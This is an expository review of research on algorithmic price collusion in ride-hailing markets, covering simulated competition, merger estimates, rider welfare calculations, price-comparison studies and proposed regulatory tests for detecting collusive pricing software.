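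value of riding with operator 1 = σx + (1 − σ)y

value of riding with operator 2 = σx + (1 − σ)(50 − y)

Riders choose the operator that leaves them better off after paying the fare, or neither if both fares exceed what the trip is worth to them. When σ is 1, riders have no loyalty and take the cheaper car, and loyalty matters more as σ falls.

Turan and Alizadeh prove that if σ is at least 0.6 and rides are cheap enough to provide, two identical operators charge equal fares and never more than a monopolist would. On any route, consumer surplus is between 1 and 16 times its monopoly level. That range is too wide to be very useful for a particular city, so they also calculated results for Manhattan using taxi trips from one afternoon in May 2019.

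| Riders' weight on the trip itself (σ) | Change in fares with a second operator | Consumer surplus, as a multiple of the monopoly level | Each operator's profit, as a share of the monopolist's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −20% | 2.00 | 57% |
| 0.8 | −58% | 2.95 | 32% |
| 1 | −89% | 4.18 | 0 |

Competition therefore matters most where riders care least about which company picks them up. Choosing a realistic σ would require estimates from real cities.

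The monopoly in these calculations is a city with only one operator. It differs from collusion between two operators because colluding operators still give riders a choice of company. The next table shows the difference for a trip that costs $2 to provide, with σ at 0.6. The first two columns use Turan and Alizadeh's fare formulas, and the third applies their demand model to two operators that maximise their joint profit.

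| | One operator | Two competing operators | Two colluding operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare | $21.00 | $16.94 | $23.50 |
| Potential riders who travel | 63% | 92% | 72% |
| Combined profit per potential rider | $12.03 | $13.74 | $15.41 |
| Consumer surplus per potential rider | $6.57 | $13.25 | $7.84 |

Two colluding operators charge more than a single operator because most riders can use the company they prefer and will pay more for it. Compared with competition, collusion raises the fare by 39% and lowers consumer surplus by 41%. Comparing a single operator with two competing ones would understate this effect, suggesting a fare rise of only 24%. Toft and colleagues avoided this problem by adjusting demand so that one operator attracts as many riders at the historical fare as two do.

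Unlike Toft and colleagues' operators, Turan and Alizadeh's can put as many cars on the road as they need. Average waits in Turan and Alizadeh's simulations are five to seven seconds with either one operator or two. Adding a second operator increases the number of rides by 44% in their simulated Manhattan, compared with 1% in Toft and colleagues'. Riders would therefore lose more from collusion in a city where competing operators would have added cars than in one where the number of cars is fixed.

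### Too few cars and unequal fleets

The number of cars strongly affects fares even when operators compete. Toft and colleagues varied the total in Manhattan from 450 to 1,250, divided equally between the two operators. As the total rose, fares fell from 1.04 to about 0.71 and the number of riders served rose from 2,564 to 6,440. Two operators with a total of 450 cars charged slightly more than the monopolist did with 650. An authority that saw only the fares might mistake a shortage of cars for collusion.

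The shortage could also be deliberate. Combined profit was highest with 1,050 cars and slightly lower with 1,250, so operators acting together would have had a reason to stop adding cars. The simulated operators could not choose their fleet sizes, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have held cars back.

Next, Toft and colleagues divided the 650 cars unequally. With equal fleets, both operators had charged 0.96. When one had 65 cars and the other 585, the small operator charged 1.10 and the large one 0.93. The small operator earned about $36 per car over the hour, compared with $24 for the large one. The small operator had no spare cars, so it had little to gain from undercutting.

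Toft and colleagues conclude that unequal fleets reduce direct price competition, but riders did not pay more overall. The average fare, weighted by the number of riders each operator served, was about 0.95 with unequal fleets, compared with 0.96 with equal fleets.

The gap between the two fares also partly reflects how the simulated riders choose an operator. They ignore waiting time, so at equal fares the operator with 65 cars would get as many requests as the one with 585. The small operator has to charge more to turn some riders away. Real riders could see that its cars were further away and would choose the large operator more often, which might make it easier for that operator to raise its fare.

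*Strategic Dispatching Equilibrium under Competition in Multi-Regional Ride-Hailing Markets* (2026) models two companies with unequal fleets that choose how to divide their cars between two regions but do not set fares. In its numerical example, the companies serve more riders and earn a higher total profit when their fleets are closer in size. Toft and colleagues found similar results, although the number of riders served was only 2% lower with the most unequal fleet split than with the equal one.

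Fares also depend on how much riders earn. When Toft and colleagues gave the Manhattan districts different average wages, from $10 to $30 an hour, the two operators charged about 1.31 and moved cars from poorer districts to richer ones. Riders in this version earned more on average, so competitive fares would probably have been higher too. A high fare therefore cannot show collusion without a competitive fare calculated for the same riders and cars.

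### Drivers who switch platforms slowly

Ride-hailing platforms can collude over drivers' pay as well as fares. Koirala and Laine (2024), in *Algorithmic collusion in a two-sided market*, simulate two platforms that use PPO, the method that had produced competitive prices in some simulations and near-monopoly profits in others. For each route, a platform sets a fare per mile and driver pay per mile, and keeps the difference.

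The simulated city has two locations, 1,500 drivers and 5,000 passengers. Drivers pay 5 per mile for fuel, and public transport costs passengers 10 per mile. After the two platforms set fares and pay, drivers split between them. Passengers then choose a platform or public transport based on the fare and a waiting cost that rises with the number of passengers per driver. The platforms can see where drivers and passengers have gone, but not each other's fares or pay.

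Koirala and Laine simulated one market where drivers switch platforms quickly and another where they switch slowly, using the same algorithm settings in both. At each step, the model tries ten random changes to how drivers are divided between the platforms and keeps the one that earns drivers the most. Any number of drivers can move at once in the fast market, while in the slow market the share of drivers working for a platform can change by at most five percentage points per step.

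When drivers switched quickly, the platforms kept raising pay to attract them until pay was close to the fare and profits almost disappeared. When drivers switched slowly, pay fell towards 5 per mile, just enough to cover fuel, and both platforms stayed profitable.

In the slow market, most of the harm falls on drivers. Suppose a passenger pays 50 for a five-mile trip, or 10 per mile. If competition has raised driver pay to match the fare, the driver receives 50 and has 25 left after fuel. If pay is 5 per mile, the driver receives 25, all of which goes to fuel, and the platform keeps the other 25. The passenger pays the same in both cases, so a study of fares alone would find no harm.

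Koirala and Laine interpret the low pay as collusion. Their earlier theoretical paper, *Decreasing Wages in Gig Economy* (2024), supports this view by showing that competition removes all profit if riders and drivers use both platforms and see no difference between them. The two platforms can then make money only by colluding on pay alone or on both fares and pay.

That reasoning is less convincing when drivers are slow to move. A platform that raises its pay bears the cost immediately but gains drivers only gradually, so it may prefer to pay little even if it expects no retaliation. Low pay could then reflect each platform's own power over its drivers rather than collusion. Forcing one platform to raise its pay would help separate the two explanations by showing whether the rise was profitable and how the rival reacted, but Koirala and Laine did not try this. They also set a minimum pay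 of 5, so the programs may simply have lowered pay to that minimum. They stress that the model is stylised and that they are not accusing any real platform of collusion.

Drivers can also leave ride-hailing. *Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets* (Ghasemi, de Ruijter and colleagues, 2025) includes this option in a simulation of Amsterdam, where 200 potential drivers can earn €12 an hour elsewhere. The two platforms adjust their fares every 50 days but always take 20% of the fare, so they cannot cut drivers' pay rates without cutting fares. Fares settled at €1.40 per kilometre, and the 85 drivers who stayed earned €12.50 an hour on average. The alternative job protected average pay better than individual pay, since about 45% of these drivers earned less than €12 an hour.

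Ghasemi and colleagues then guaranteed that drivers would earn 20% more than they could elsewhere. The table shows how this also affected riders and platforms. The last column gives the results when platforms responded by locking out the less active drivers.

| | No guarantee | Guaranteed pay | Guaranteed pay, with lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active drivers | 85 | 175 | 65 |
| Average pay per hour | €12.50 | €14.20 | €15.30 |
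| Fare per kilometre | €1.40 | €1.60 | €1.60 |
| Riders | 866 | 819 | 630 |
| Average wait (minutes) | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Each platform's daily profit | €222 | −€2,400 | −€172 |

The guarantee raised pay but attracted more drivers than the platforms needed. Locking drivers out limited the platforms' losses, but riders paid more and waited longer than without the guarantee. Ghasemi and colleagues calculated neither a competitive nor a monopoly fare, so their results don't show whether the original €1.40 was too high.

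### Network effects and the outside option

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*, study how links between two groups of customers affect Q-learning. Two platforms each charge both groups, and the value of joining a platform depends on who else has joined. Riders, for example, benefit when a platform has more drivers, while drivers compete with each other for riders.

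Each program sees the prices that both platforms charged both groups in the previous period. It learns over 500 million periods, with a discount factor of only 0.05. With no links between customers, Δ was about 0.30. It rose above 0.7 when the members of each group strongly benefited from one another's presence, or when each group strongly benefited from the other. With links like those in ride-hailing, Δ stayed only slightly above 0.30, because competition among drivers offset the benefits.

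Chica and colleagues describe these outcomes as consistent with tacit collusion. When they forced one platform to charge the competitive price for a period, prices returned to their earlier pattern in about 90% of runs. This is weak evidence of punishment, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that Q-learning prices return to the same place from almost any starting point. The programs also chose the best long-run reply, or a price next to it, only 29% to 50% of the time.

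The low discount factor does not rule out collusion, but it makes strong punishment less plausible. At a Δ of 0.30, with no links between customers, the demand formula implies that undercutting could raise a platform's profit by only about 0.3% for one period. Prices at that level could persist with very little punishment, or because the program chose from a limited list of prices.

The outside option had a clearer effect. Δ was at least 0.55 in the main examples when that option was poor, and around 0.3 when it was good. Chica and colleagues therefore suggest that cities could reduce collusion between ride-hailing platforms by improving public transport and adding options such as electric bikes. However, their simulations improve the outside option for riders and drivers at once, whereas a better bus service mainly helps riders.

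A better alternative to ride-hailing, such as the bus, also limits how much collusion can raise prices, whatever the software has learned. If the bus became worth 0.25 more to every traveller in the standard two-firm market, in the same units as the price, the competitive price would fall only from 1.47 to 1.44, but the monopoly price would fall from 1.92 to 1.75. Full collusion would then raise the price by 0.31 instead of 0.45.

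## Fares and rider welfare in real ride-hailing markets

None of the studies below measures collusion between ride-hailing platforms' pricing algorithms. The closest evidence from real markets shows what happens when competition weakens for other reasons, such as platforms merging or riders not comparing prices. This evidence gives a rough idea of how much riders could lose if the algorithms colluded.

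### A simulated merger in New York

*Competing Platforms and Transport Equilibrium* (Rosaia, 2024) studies the two large platforms in New York City. Between May and July 2019, software requested quotes from both platforms every few seconds at a dense grid of points across Manhattan and much of Brooklyn, Queens and the Bronx. This area accounts for about 75% of the city's ride-hailing trips. Each reply gave the fare, the expected wait and the positions of the eight nearest idle drivers.

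Riders waited about 3.5 minutes and paid about $19 per trip, and drivers received about $12.50. Drivers had a passenger only 53% of the time. Many drivers worked for both platforms, but they were available on both at once for less than 5% of their idle time. As a result, a rider who ordered on one app often missed a closer driver who was waiting for a request on the other.

In Rosaia's model, fitted to these data, riders choose between the two platforms and other transport based on fares and wait times. Drivers decide when, where and for which platform to work. Each platform sets a fare and a driver pay rate for every route and hour of the week, taking the other's choices as given.

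In one simulation of this market, the platforms merge, and a single owner sets all fares and can send any idle driver to any rider. In another, the platforms still compete on fares, but every idle driver is available to both, an arrangement known as interoperability.

| Change from the 2019 market | Merger | Interoperability |
|---|---|---|
| Fares | +4.2% | −1.2% |
| Average wait | −9.4% | −9.9% |
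| Trips | −1.7% | +1.5% |
| Driver pay per trip | −3.6% | −3.8% |
| Drivers at work | −10% | −7.5% |
| Platforms' yearly profit | +$155 million | +$43 million |
| Riders' yearly surplus | −$82 million | +$56 million |

These figures come from the 2024 draft. In the version Rosaia published in *Econometrica* in 2025, the merger raises fares by 4%, costs riders $77 million a year and reduces traffic by 8%. Interoperability increases riders' surplus by $63 million a year and reduces traffic by 6%.

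Drivers serve both platforms in both simulated changes, so comparing the two isolates the effect of competition. Under the merger, fares are 5.5% higher, waits are almost the same, and riders are $139 million a year worse off ($140 million in the published version). This is a better estimate of the cost of joint pricing than the $77 million, which subtracts the benefit of sharing drivers.

The losses varied by area. Fares rose most in southern Manhattan, where cars are already close to riders and so sharing drivers saves little, and rose less in outer areas, where sharing saved more.

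The model is less informative about drivers because it assumes that they join or leave until their weekly earnings, minus what they could earn elsewhere, return to the original level. A merger can therefore reduce the number of drivers but not make those who remain worse off. Low pay caused most of the harm in Koirala and Laine's simulations, which suggests that this assumption could hide an important harm.

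The results also depend on how much the platforms prioritise profit. Rosaia found that both charged less than their profit-maximising fares. To match the observed fares, the model assumes that each platform values riders' surplus as well as profit, with the larger one valuing a dollar of surplus as much as 78 cents of profit. It assumes the merged firm would also value riders' surplus, in which case the merger would increase total welfare by $72 million a year. If the platforms cared only about profit, the merger would raise fares by more and reduce total welfare by $295 million a year. Pricing software trained only to maximise profit would be closer to this second case.

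These estimates give no sign of collusion in 2019, because they imply that a platform could have profitably raised its fares on its own, which means fares were below the competitive level. But they assume that riders respond only weakly to fares. If riders respond more strongly over months than they do on the day, fares in 2019 may have been at or above the competitive level.

### Why collusion could be worse for riders than a merger

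A merger gives each rider access to more cars. In Rosaia's data, the larger platform had 9.6 idle drivers per square kilometre and the smaller one had 5.6, so a merged platform could offer every rider all 15.2. Based on the estimated link between idle drivers and waits, this alone would shorten waits by about 26% for the larger platform's riders and 49% for the smaller one's. In the simulated merger, waits fell by only 9%, because the merged firm ran fewer cars, which offset much of the gain.

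Riders did get a shorter wait in return for the higher fare. A 4.2% rise adds about 80 cents to a $19 trip. The wait falls by about 20 seconds, which is worth about 22 cents to a rider who values time at $40 an hour, a typical figure in the New York estimates.

Two platforms could collude on fares through their software and still keep their drivers on separate networks. Linking their dispatch systems would require the companies to cooperate openly, which tacit collusion on fares does not. If the networks stayed separate, riders would pay the extra 80 cents without getting the 22 cents back. Waits could still shorten a little, because higher fares mean fewer trips and more idle cars, but some drivers would leave once they had less work.

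Collusion could also raise fares by more than a merger would. The merged firm pays drivers 3.6% less per trip because they spend less time without a passenger, and it passes some of this saving on to riders. Colluding platforms with separate networks would not have this saving to pass on.

*Mergers Between On-Demand Service Platforms* also models a trade-off, in which a merger reduces competition on prices and wages but lets workers from both platforms serve all customers. Combining networks also benefits shared rides, in which passengers with similar routes travel in the same car. *Quantifying the uneven efficiency benefits of ridesharing market integration* (2023) uses Uber, Lyft and Via trip data from Manhattan to estimate that combining the three companies' trips would make such sharing 13.3% more efficient and save about 5% of vehicle hours.

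Some platforms may not want to share their drivers, even if riders would benefit. In *Competitive ride-sourcing market with a third-party integrator*, a separate company combines competing platforms into one service while each keeps setting its own fares. Total demand and social welfare rise, but when cars are plentiful, larger platforms may earn less. A dominant platform could therefore have a reason to refuse to join, although combined profit rose in a simulation of two New York platforms.

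### Singapore after Grab bought Uber's business

In March 2018, Uber sold its Southeast Asian business to Grab, its closest competitor in Singapore, for a 27.5% stake in Grab. The Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore (CCCS) ruled that the deal had substantially reduced competition. According to CCCS's *Grab-Uber Merger* (2018), effective fares rose by 10% to 15% afterwards.

An effective fare is what the rider pays after promotions, so it can rise while the listed fare stays the same. If a platform cuts the average discount on a $20 trip from $3 to $1, the effective fare rises from $17 to $19, or about 12%. Riders had complained about smaller and less frequent promotions, and in July 2018 Grab also made its reward points harder to earn and worth less. A study of listed fares alone could have missed most of the increase.

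The 10% to 15% fare increase comes from comparing fares before and after the deal. CCCS's summary does not compare Singapore with a city where Uber and Grab kept competing, so it does not rule out that some of the promotions would have ended anyway. However, CCCS concluded from the companies' internal documents that Uber would have stayed in Singapore without the deal. Temporary restrictions on the companies from April 2018 may have kept fares from rising further.

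Singapore's increase is two to four times the 4% increase in the New York simulation. Part of the gap may arise because the Singapore figure includes promotions. The simulated New York firm also continued to give weight to riders' interests after the merger, and Grab may have given them less. Singapore's increase is within the range of 6% to 34% that Toft and colleagues' robotaxi simulations imply.

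Grab still had about 80% of the market when the investigation ended, even though high fares should attract new competitors. CCCS found that small entrants struggled to attract enough drivers and riders, partly because Grab had exclusive arrangements with taxi companies, car rental partners and some drivers. Similar barriers could keep new competitors out of a market where two platforms collude.

The regulator fined both companies and ordered Grab to end the exclusive arrangements. It also told Grab to keep the pricing algorithm and driver commission rates it had used before the merger, including its limit on surge pricing. These orders would end if a competitor held at least 30% of rides for six months in a row. Grab could still decide how much to offer in promotions, even though cuts to promotions had helped raise effective fares.

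### What a fare rise would cost riders

New York's figures allow a rough estimate of what riders would lose if collusion raised fares. In 2019, the two platforms provided about 15 million trips a month citywide. The area Rosaia studied had 75% of those trips, and at $19 each, riders spent about $2.6 billion a year on them.

Suppose fares rise by a fraction r. Riders who still travel pay r more on every dollar. Others stop using the platforms, and lose less, because they were free to keep paying and chose not to. If demand is roughly a straight line, they lose half the increase on average. This gives

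loss ≈ r × spending × (1 − εr/2)

where ε, the elasticity of demand, is the percentage fall in trips when fares rise by 1%. It has to describe ride-hailing as a whole, because a rider can't avoid the increase by switching platforms if both have raised their fares.

With an elasticity of 1, fare rises of 4%, 10% and 15% would cost riders about $101 million, $244 million and $356 million a year. The evidence suggests a lower elasticity. Rosaia uses 0.6, based on two earlier studies. *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025) describes an experiment that offered random groups of riders in five Latin American cities discounts of 10% or 20% and found an average elasticity of 0.633. Cohen and colleagues used price differences created by Uber's pricing software and found an elasticity of 0.608 for New York.

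The table repeats the calculation with an elasticity of 0.6, for 2019 and for the $5.32 billion that riders spent citywide in 2024.

| Fare rise | 2019, elasticity 1 | 2019, elasticity 0.6 | 2024, elasticity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $101 million | $101 million | $210 million |
| 10% | $244 million | $249 million | $516 million |
| 15% | $356 million | $367 million | $762 million |

The elasticity hardly changes the loss to riders, because most of that loss is the extra money paid by people who keep riding. It has a larger effect on the number of trips. In 2019, a 10% fare rise would have removed about 8 million of the area's 135 million yearly trips with an elasticity of 0.6, and 13.5 million with an elasticity of 1. The 2024 figures are higher mainly because total spending was higher and they cover the whole city. They are also slightly too high, because the spending includes taxes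 and fees that would not all rise with the fare.

The formula leaves out waiting time, but it can be checked against the simulated merger. For a 4.2% fare rise, it gives a rider loss of $106 million for 2019. Shorter waits, worth 22 cents on each of 135 million trips, offset about $30 million of that, leaving a loss of about $77 million, close to the full model's $82 million. If the platforms raised fares by the same amount without sharing drivers, riders would lose the whole $106 million.

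These fare rises are examples, and collusion could push fares higher. With an elasticity of 0.6, if the platforms raised fares together by 10%, riders would take only 6% fewer trips, so the platforms would collect about 3% more money from fewer rides. They would gain from further increases until riders became more sensitive to price or a regulator stepped in.

Riders probably become more sensitive to a fare change over time. Discount experiments and surges show how they respond to a temporary change, but after a permanent increase they could also buy a car, change their commute or move. A larger long-run elasticity would limit how far the platforms could profitably raise fares.

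Estimates for individual platforms are less consistent. In *Ride-Hailing Fares and Demand Interactions*, Paithankar, Kockelman and Gurumurthy (2025) use about 9.8 million New York trips from September 2024 to estimate that a fare rise of $1 per mile would reduce demand by 5.8% for Uber and 64% for Lyft. Uber's average fare was a little over $6 per mile, so this implies an elasticity of less than 0.4 for Uber. That is hard to reconcile with 0.6 for both platforms together, because an increase by Uber alone also gives its riders a reason to switch to Lyft. The researchers used changes in the weather to separate cause from effect, but weather that changes demand is less useful for showing how riders respond to fares than for showing how fares respond to demand.

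The burden would also vary between neighbourhoods. *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* (Hall, 2026) reviews studies of ride-hailing taxes, which raise the cost of a trip much as collusion would. Passengers bore most of the tax, and demand fell least where public transport was poor and few people owned cars. One of these studies found that minority neighbourhoods paid a disproportionate share because they tended to have fewer alternatives.

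Software that changes fares frequently can also benefit riders. Castillo estimates that surge pricing increases riders' surplus by 3.57% of what they spend, compared with a uniform price level chosen by Uber. A general fare rise of about 3.6% would cancel that gain.

### Riders who open only one app

Fares can also stay high because riders don't compare them. In *Leaving Money on the Dashboard*, Fossett, Luca and Xu (2025) measured how much New Yorkers could save by checking both Uber and Lyft. They sampled real trips from city records and requested quotes for matching trips on both apps during one week in February 2025. After removing failed and mismatched requests, they had 2,238 pairs of quotes.

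The average fare gap between the two apps was $3.53, or 14.3% of the average fare. It was $1.83 for the shortest fifth of trips and $6.74 for the longest fifth. Uber was more than $1 more expensive in about 42% of pairs of fares and more than $1 cheaper in about 33%, so riders could not save money just by always using the same app. The cheaper app did not usually have the longer wait.

Few people seem to compare prices between Uber and Lyft. In a separate panel of 4,016 mobile devices tracked in late 2023, people who opened one app also opened the other on the same day only 16.1% of the time. This figure may overstate how often they compared prices, since someone might take one trip with Uber and a later one with Lyft.

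Comparing fares would usually be worth the effort. Opening a second app saves $1.78 on average, including trips on which it saves nothing. If checking takes a minute and a rider's time is worth $28.80 an hour, the check costs 48 cents. Fossett and colleagues calculate that riders who weighed these amounts would compare fares 97% of the time. To explain how often riders actually compare, they would have to value their time at $209 an hour or need more than seven minutes to get a quote. It seems likelier that they act out of habit or don't know how large the fare gaps are.

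They estimate that New Yorkers miss out on savings of about $300 million a year, or 5.7% of their spending, by not comparing fares. After subtracting 48 cents for each extra check, the figure is about $220 million. Both figures assume that the platforms would keep their fares the same if everyone started comparing, but they would probably have to compete harder.

Suppose 100 riders will each pay up to $24 for a trip that costs either of two platforms $16 to provide. Forty-two check only the first platform, 42 check only the second, and 16 check both and take the cheaper. By charging $24, a platform can earn $8 from each of its own 42 riders, or $336, even if it loses all 16 who compare. If it undercuts its rival, it serves 58 riders and must earn at least $5.79 from each to do as well, so it will never charge less than $21.79. If all 100 riders compared, competition would push the fare down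 to $16.

Neither platform in this example rewards or punishes the other. Each gains by slightly undercutting its rival until fares fall to $21.79, when it would do better to return to $24. Neither can settle on a single fare, so in equilibrium both vary their fares unpredictably. This would produce gaps like those Fossett and colleagues found, with sometimes one app cheaper and sometimes the other.

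Rosaia's estimates also suggest that few riders switch platforms in response to fares. If the larger platform raised its fare for a typical 16-minute trip by $1, its share of the two platforms' riders would fall only from 75% to about 74%. The model assumes that all riders see both fares, but the response could be just as weak if most riders checked only one app.

If few riders compare fares, a platform also has less to gain by breaking from collusion, because undercutting wins few extra customers. But punishment is weaker too, because a rival that retaliates with low fares takes few riders away. The overall effect could be to make collusion easier or harder to sustain.

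### What price gaps can show about collusion

Price gaps between platforms can arise with or without collusion. Two colluding platforms could keep their average fares high while each adjusts individual fares to where its own drivers are. They could also take turns being cheaper, or leave certain districts to each other. Without collusion, gaps could come from riders who don't compare fares, or from differences in costs and in the number of cars nearby.

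Similar prices are no clearer as evidence of collusion. In 2019, average fares on the two New York platforms were $19.40 and $19.50. Collusion could have kept them close, but so could competition between two companies with similar costs. Fare changes are as hard to interpret as price cuts at petrol stations, because rain or a concert can raise both platforms' fares at once.

The gaps in quoted fares may also differ from the gaps in what riders pay. Fossett and colleagues left out discounts, but Uber offered their new account a discount on 90% of the trips, and it stayed at about 30% for most of the week. Lyft offered the account none. With discounts included, Uber would have been the cheaper app for this rider far more often.

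### Different fares for the same trip in 2026

Fares vary widely even within one app. For Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, 174 volunteers checked Uber and Lyft fares in March and April 2026. On each of 30 routes, dozens of them requested a price for the same trip within a few minutes of one another. The median difference between the lowest and highest groups of prices was 42.4%.

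For an 8-mile Uber trip from Manhattan's Chinatown to Queens, 17 volunteers saw fares of about $47.95. Ten others saw lower fares, three of them under $40, and two saw higher fares, one nearly $49 and the other almost $50. In Atlanta, 37 people checked a 5-mile Lyft trip within the same minute. Before discounts, most fares were about $12.93 or $14.99. After discounts, fares ranged from $2.28 to $14.99.

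The 42.4% is the gap between the highest and lowest quotes in a group, so it can't be compared directly with the 14% gap between Uber and Lyft, which is between two quotes. But it does suggest that comparison shopping is harder, because a rider who checks both apps learns only what each platform offers that rider at that moment, which may differ from what a friend sees.

Almost half of the fares came with an advertised discount, and Consumer Reports judged 12.4% of these discounts to be fake. On one route in Florida, a rider saw a fare of $82.08 reduced to $65.95, while about 40 others saw nearly the same final price with no discount mentioned. Riders who believe they already have a bargain have less reason to compare prices on another app.

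Uber and Lyft both deny inventing discounts and say that they personalise promotions but not base fares. Uber argues that two requests made moments apart are different trips, because the market changes nearly every second. Lyft says that dozens of people checking the same route may have raised the price. Many volunteers saw almost identical fares, which makes it less likely that constant market changes explain all the differences. But Consumer Reports could not control for the supply of drivers, their distance from each rider or changes in traffic, so the tests do not show how much of the variation in fares depended on the rider.

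Private discounts could make collusion harder to maintain. Each platform can request quotes from the other's app, but it can't see what the other offers millions of individual customers, so it might miss a price cut made through promotions. However, hiding rivals' actions did little to stop collusion in Calzolari and colleagues' simulations.

Platforms also seem to keep more of each fare than they used to. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School found that Uber's share rose from 32% in 2022 to 42% by the end of 2024. In Portland, Oregon, Consumer Reports compared riders' and drivers' receipts for the same trips and found that Uber and Lyft kept between 43% and 49.5%. Uber's ride-hailing profit also rose from almost $2.1 billion in 2019 to nearly $7.9 billion in 2025, while Lyft went from a loss of about $679 million to a profit of nearly $529 million.

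Collusion could produce this pattern, but so could two companies that separately stopped keeping fares low to attract customers. Either way, New York's 2019 data may be a poor guide to fares today. The simulated merger raised fares by only 4% because the platforms were giving up profit for the benefit of riders. If they now put more weight on profit, a merger or successful collusion would probably raise fares more.

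### Robotaxis as competitors

Robotaxis give riders in some cities another choice, but so far they have been more expensive. Hall cites 2025 price comparisons in which Waymo, the largest American operator, charged 31% to 41% more than Uber or Lyft for similar trips. Some riders prefer a car without a driver and would switch after a small increase in Uber's and Lyft's fares. Riders who care mostly about price would have little reason to switch until those fares rose by almost a third.

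Waymo was also still small. In May 2025, it provided more than 250,000 rides a week across four cities, or about 13 million a year, while New Yorkers alone took about 203 million ride-hailing trips in 2024. Waymo planned to operate in 17 cities by the end of 2026, and Hall expects ride-hailing to grow considerably if self-driving cars make it much cheaper. Robotaxis would then limit what Uber and Lyft could charge, as long as the robotaxi operators' pricing software kept competing with theirs.

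## Tests, remedies and the law

Published fares don't show whether two platforms are colluding, but a competition authority can also demand the pricing software, the instructions staff gave it, and records of prices and sales. Researchers have designed several tests that use such material, though they have tried them mainly in theory and in simulated markets.

### Checking what the software reads

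Harrington suggested that the law could ban pricing rules that depend on a rival's past prices, since a program that never sees those prices would seem unable to punish a price cut. He suggested this for a market as simple as the one Calvano and colleagues simulated, and did not propose it for real firms.

Even in the simple market, the ban might not keep prices low. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) tested similar Q-learning programs but gave each one only its own last price as input. Each program had five prices to choose from, and the products were closer substitutes than in the original study. Over 100 runs, prices and profits ended closer to monopoly levels than to competitive ones.

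Courthoud then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The rival program, which couldn't detect the cut, kept its price high. The first program lowered its price further, earned less for a couple of periods, and then returned to the high price, so in effect it had learned to punish itself for the cut.

A made-up example shows why a program might not learn to undercut a rival that never reacts. Suppose the high price earns 0.32 per period and a lower price earns 0.35, but the program has learned to follow any cut with one period at a very low price that earns 0.20. With a discount factor of 0.95, keeping the high price is worth 6.40. Cutting once, spending a period at the very low price and then returning to the high price is worth 6.32, so cutting looks worse. Staying at the lower price for good would be worth 7.00, but to discover this, the program would have to try the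 lower price at random twice in a row, which is very unlikely once it has nearly stopped experimenting.

Courthoud argues that this behaviour fits Harrington's definition of collusion, since the strategy rewards a high price and punishes a cut. But Harrington also treats one firm's influence on its rivals' future prices as the defining feature, and here neither firm has that influence. The result looks more like a failure to learn, which happens to benefit both firms. Buyers pay the high price whether or not this is collusion, and an inspector who checked only the inputs would find nothing wrong.

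The same check would also flag software that competes. A seller that tracks its rivals can match their price cuts, and in Wu and Zeevi's market such sellers reached competitive profits. Hiding rivals' prices lowered prices in some of the language-model experiments but barely changed fares in Toft and colleagues' simulated Manhattan.

### Retraining one program

A program that can learn to collude should also be able to learn to exploit a rival that is colluding. Courthoud tested this by freezing one program after training and making the other start experimenting again. The retrained program found a more profitable strategy, whether or not the programs could see each other's prices. When Courthoud repeated the test against a rival that always charged the competitive price, the retrained program kept charging that price because it had nothing to exploit.

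This test would miss the most stable form of collusion. Suppose the frozen rival follows the textbook rule and punishes any price cut permanently. The retrained program can't find a better long-run strategy, so the test gives the same result as it would under competition. The test worked on Q-learning programs because their punishments were too weak to deter a well-planned price cut, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also found.

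The test can also flag collusion where there is none. A rival that charges a high price because it has learned badly, or because its manager never updates it, is as easy to exploit as a colluding one. Courthoud's check covers only a rival at the competitive price, so it doesn't show that the test can distinguish such rivals from colluding ones.

Courthoud acknowledges that retraining real software would be expensive, because the firm would have to charge bad prices while the program experimented. The authority would also have to stop every competitor's software from learning until the retraining finished. This could take a long time, since Courthoud's programs settled about as slowly as those of Calvano and colleagues.

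Courthoud therefore proposes a version that uses only one firm's records. The random prices a program tries while learning show how the market reacts. For each combination of a situation and a price, the investigator takes the most recent profit and what happened next, then calculates the best strategy from those records. In the simulations, the calculated strategy was more competitive than the one the program had been using, except against the rival that charged the competitive price, where the strategy didn't change. But the extra profit was hard to distinguish from noise, and it was not significant when the programs could see each other's prices. One old observation per combination is a poor guide to how a rival behaves now. A platform that sets fares for thousands of routes, in different weather and at different hours, would have no recent record for most combinations.

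### Auditing a seller's regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang's *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* proposes a test based on price and sales data that the seller hands over, so the auditor doesn't need to understand the software. The auditor uses the data to estimate what the seller would have earned at other prices and calculate its swap regret, which is how much more it could have earned by consistently replacing each price it charged with the best alternative. A seller passes if it has almost no swap regret.

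Suppose both firms in the standard two-firm market charge 1.75 and each earns 0.317 per period. If one had charged 1.59 while its rival stayed at 1.75, it would have earned 0.343. Its regret, the extra profit it missed, is 0.026 per period, or about 8% of its profit, so it fails the test.

The result depends on the seller's costs, which the auditor may not know. The firm's true cost in this market is 1. If it were 1.32, a price of 1.75 would be the most profitable reply to a rival charging 1.75, and the firm would have no regret. A firm charging the monopoly price of 1.92 could pass by claiming a cost of 1.53. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* acknowledges that sellers could pass the audit by pretending to have higher costs, and suggests that the auditor accept only costs that are reasonable for the industry. For a robotaxi operator that range could be wide, since the cost of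 a trip depends on how long the cars last and how many trips the cost of remote staff is spread over.

The auditor also needs to see sales at more than one price. A firm that has charged 1.75 every day for a year has no data on what would have happened at 1.59. The original audit required sellers to try every price occasionally. The refined version drops this requirement but assumes the highest regret consistent with the data, so a seller that rarely experiments may fail the audit even if its prices are competitive.

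Very fast rivals could cause the opposite error. If a rival matches every price cut within minutes, a seller will see in its daily records that cuts win few customers, and a high price will look like the best choice. The slow retailers in Brown and MacKay's model might therefore pass the test, although the difference in speed keeps their prices high.

The regret audit fits the economic problem better than the legal one. It detects high prices that a seller could profitably have undercut, whether or not the seller had learned to punish its rivals. But a firm can also have regret because its software is poor, and poor pricing isn't illegal. If a firm fails the audit, that would be a reason to investigate it further, perhaps by reading its internal messages.

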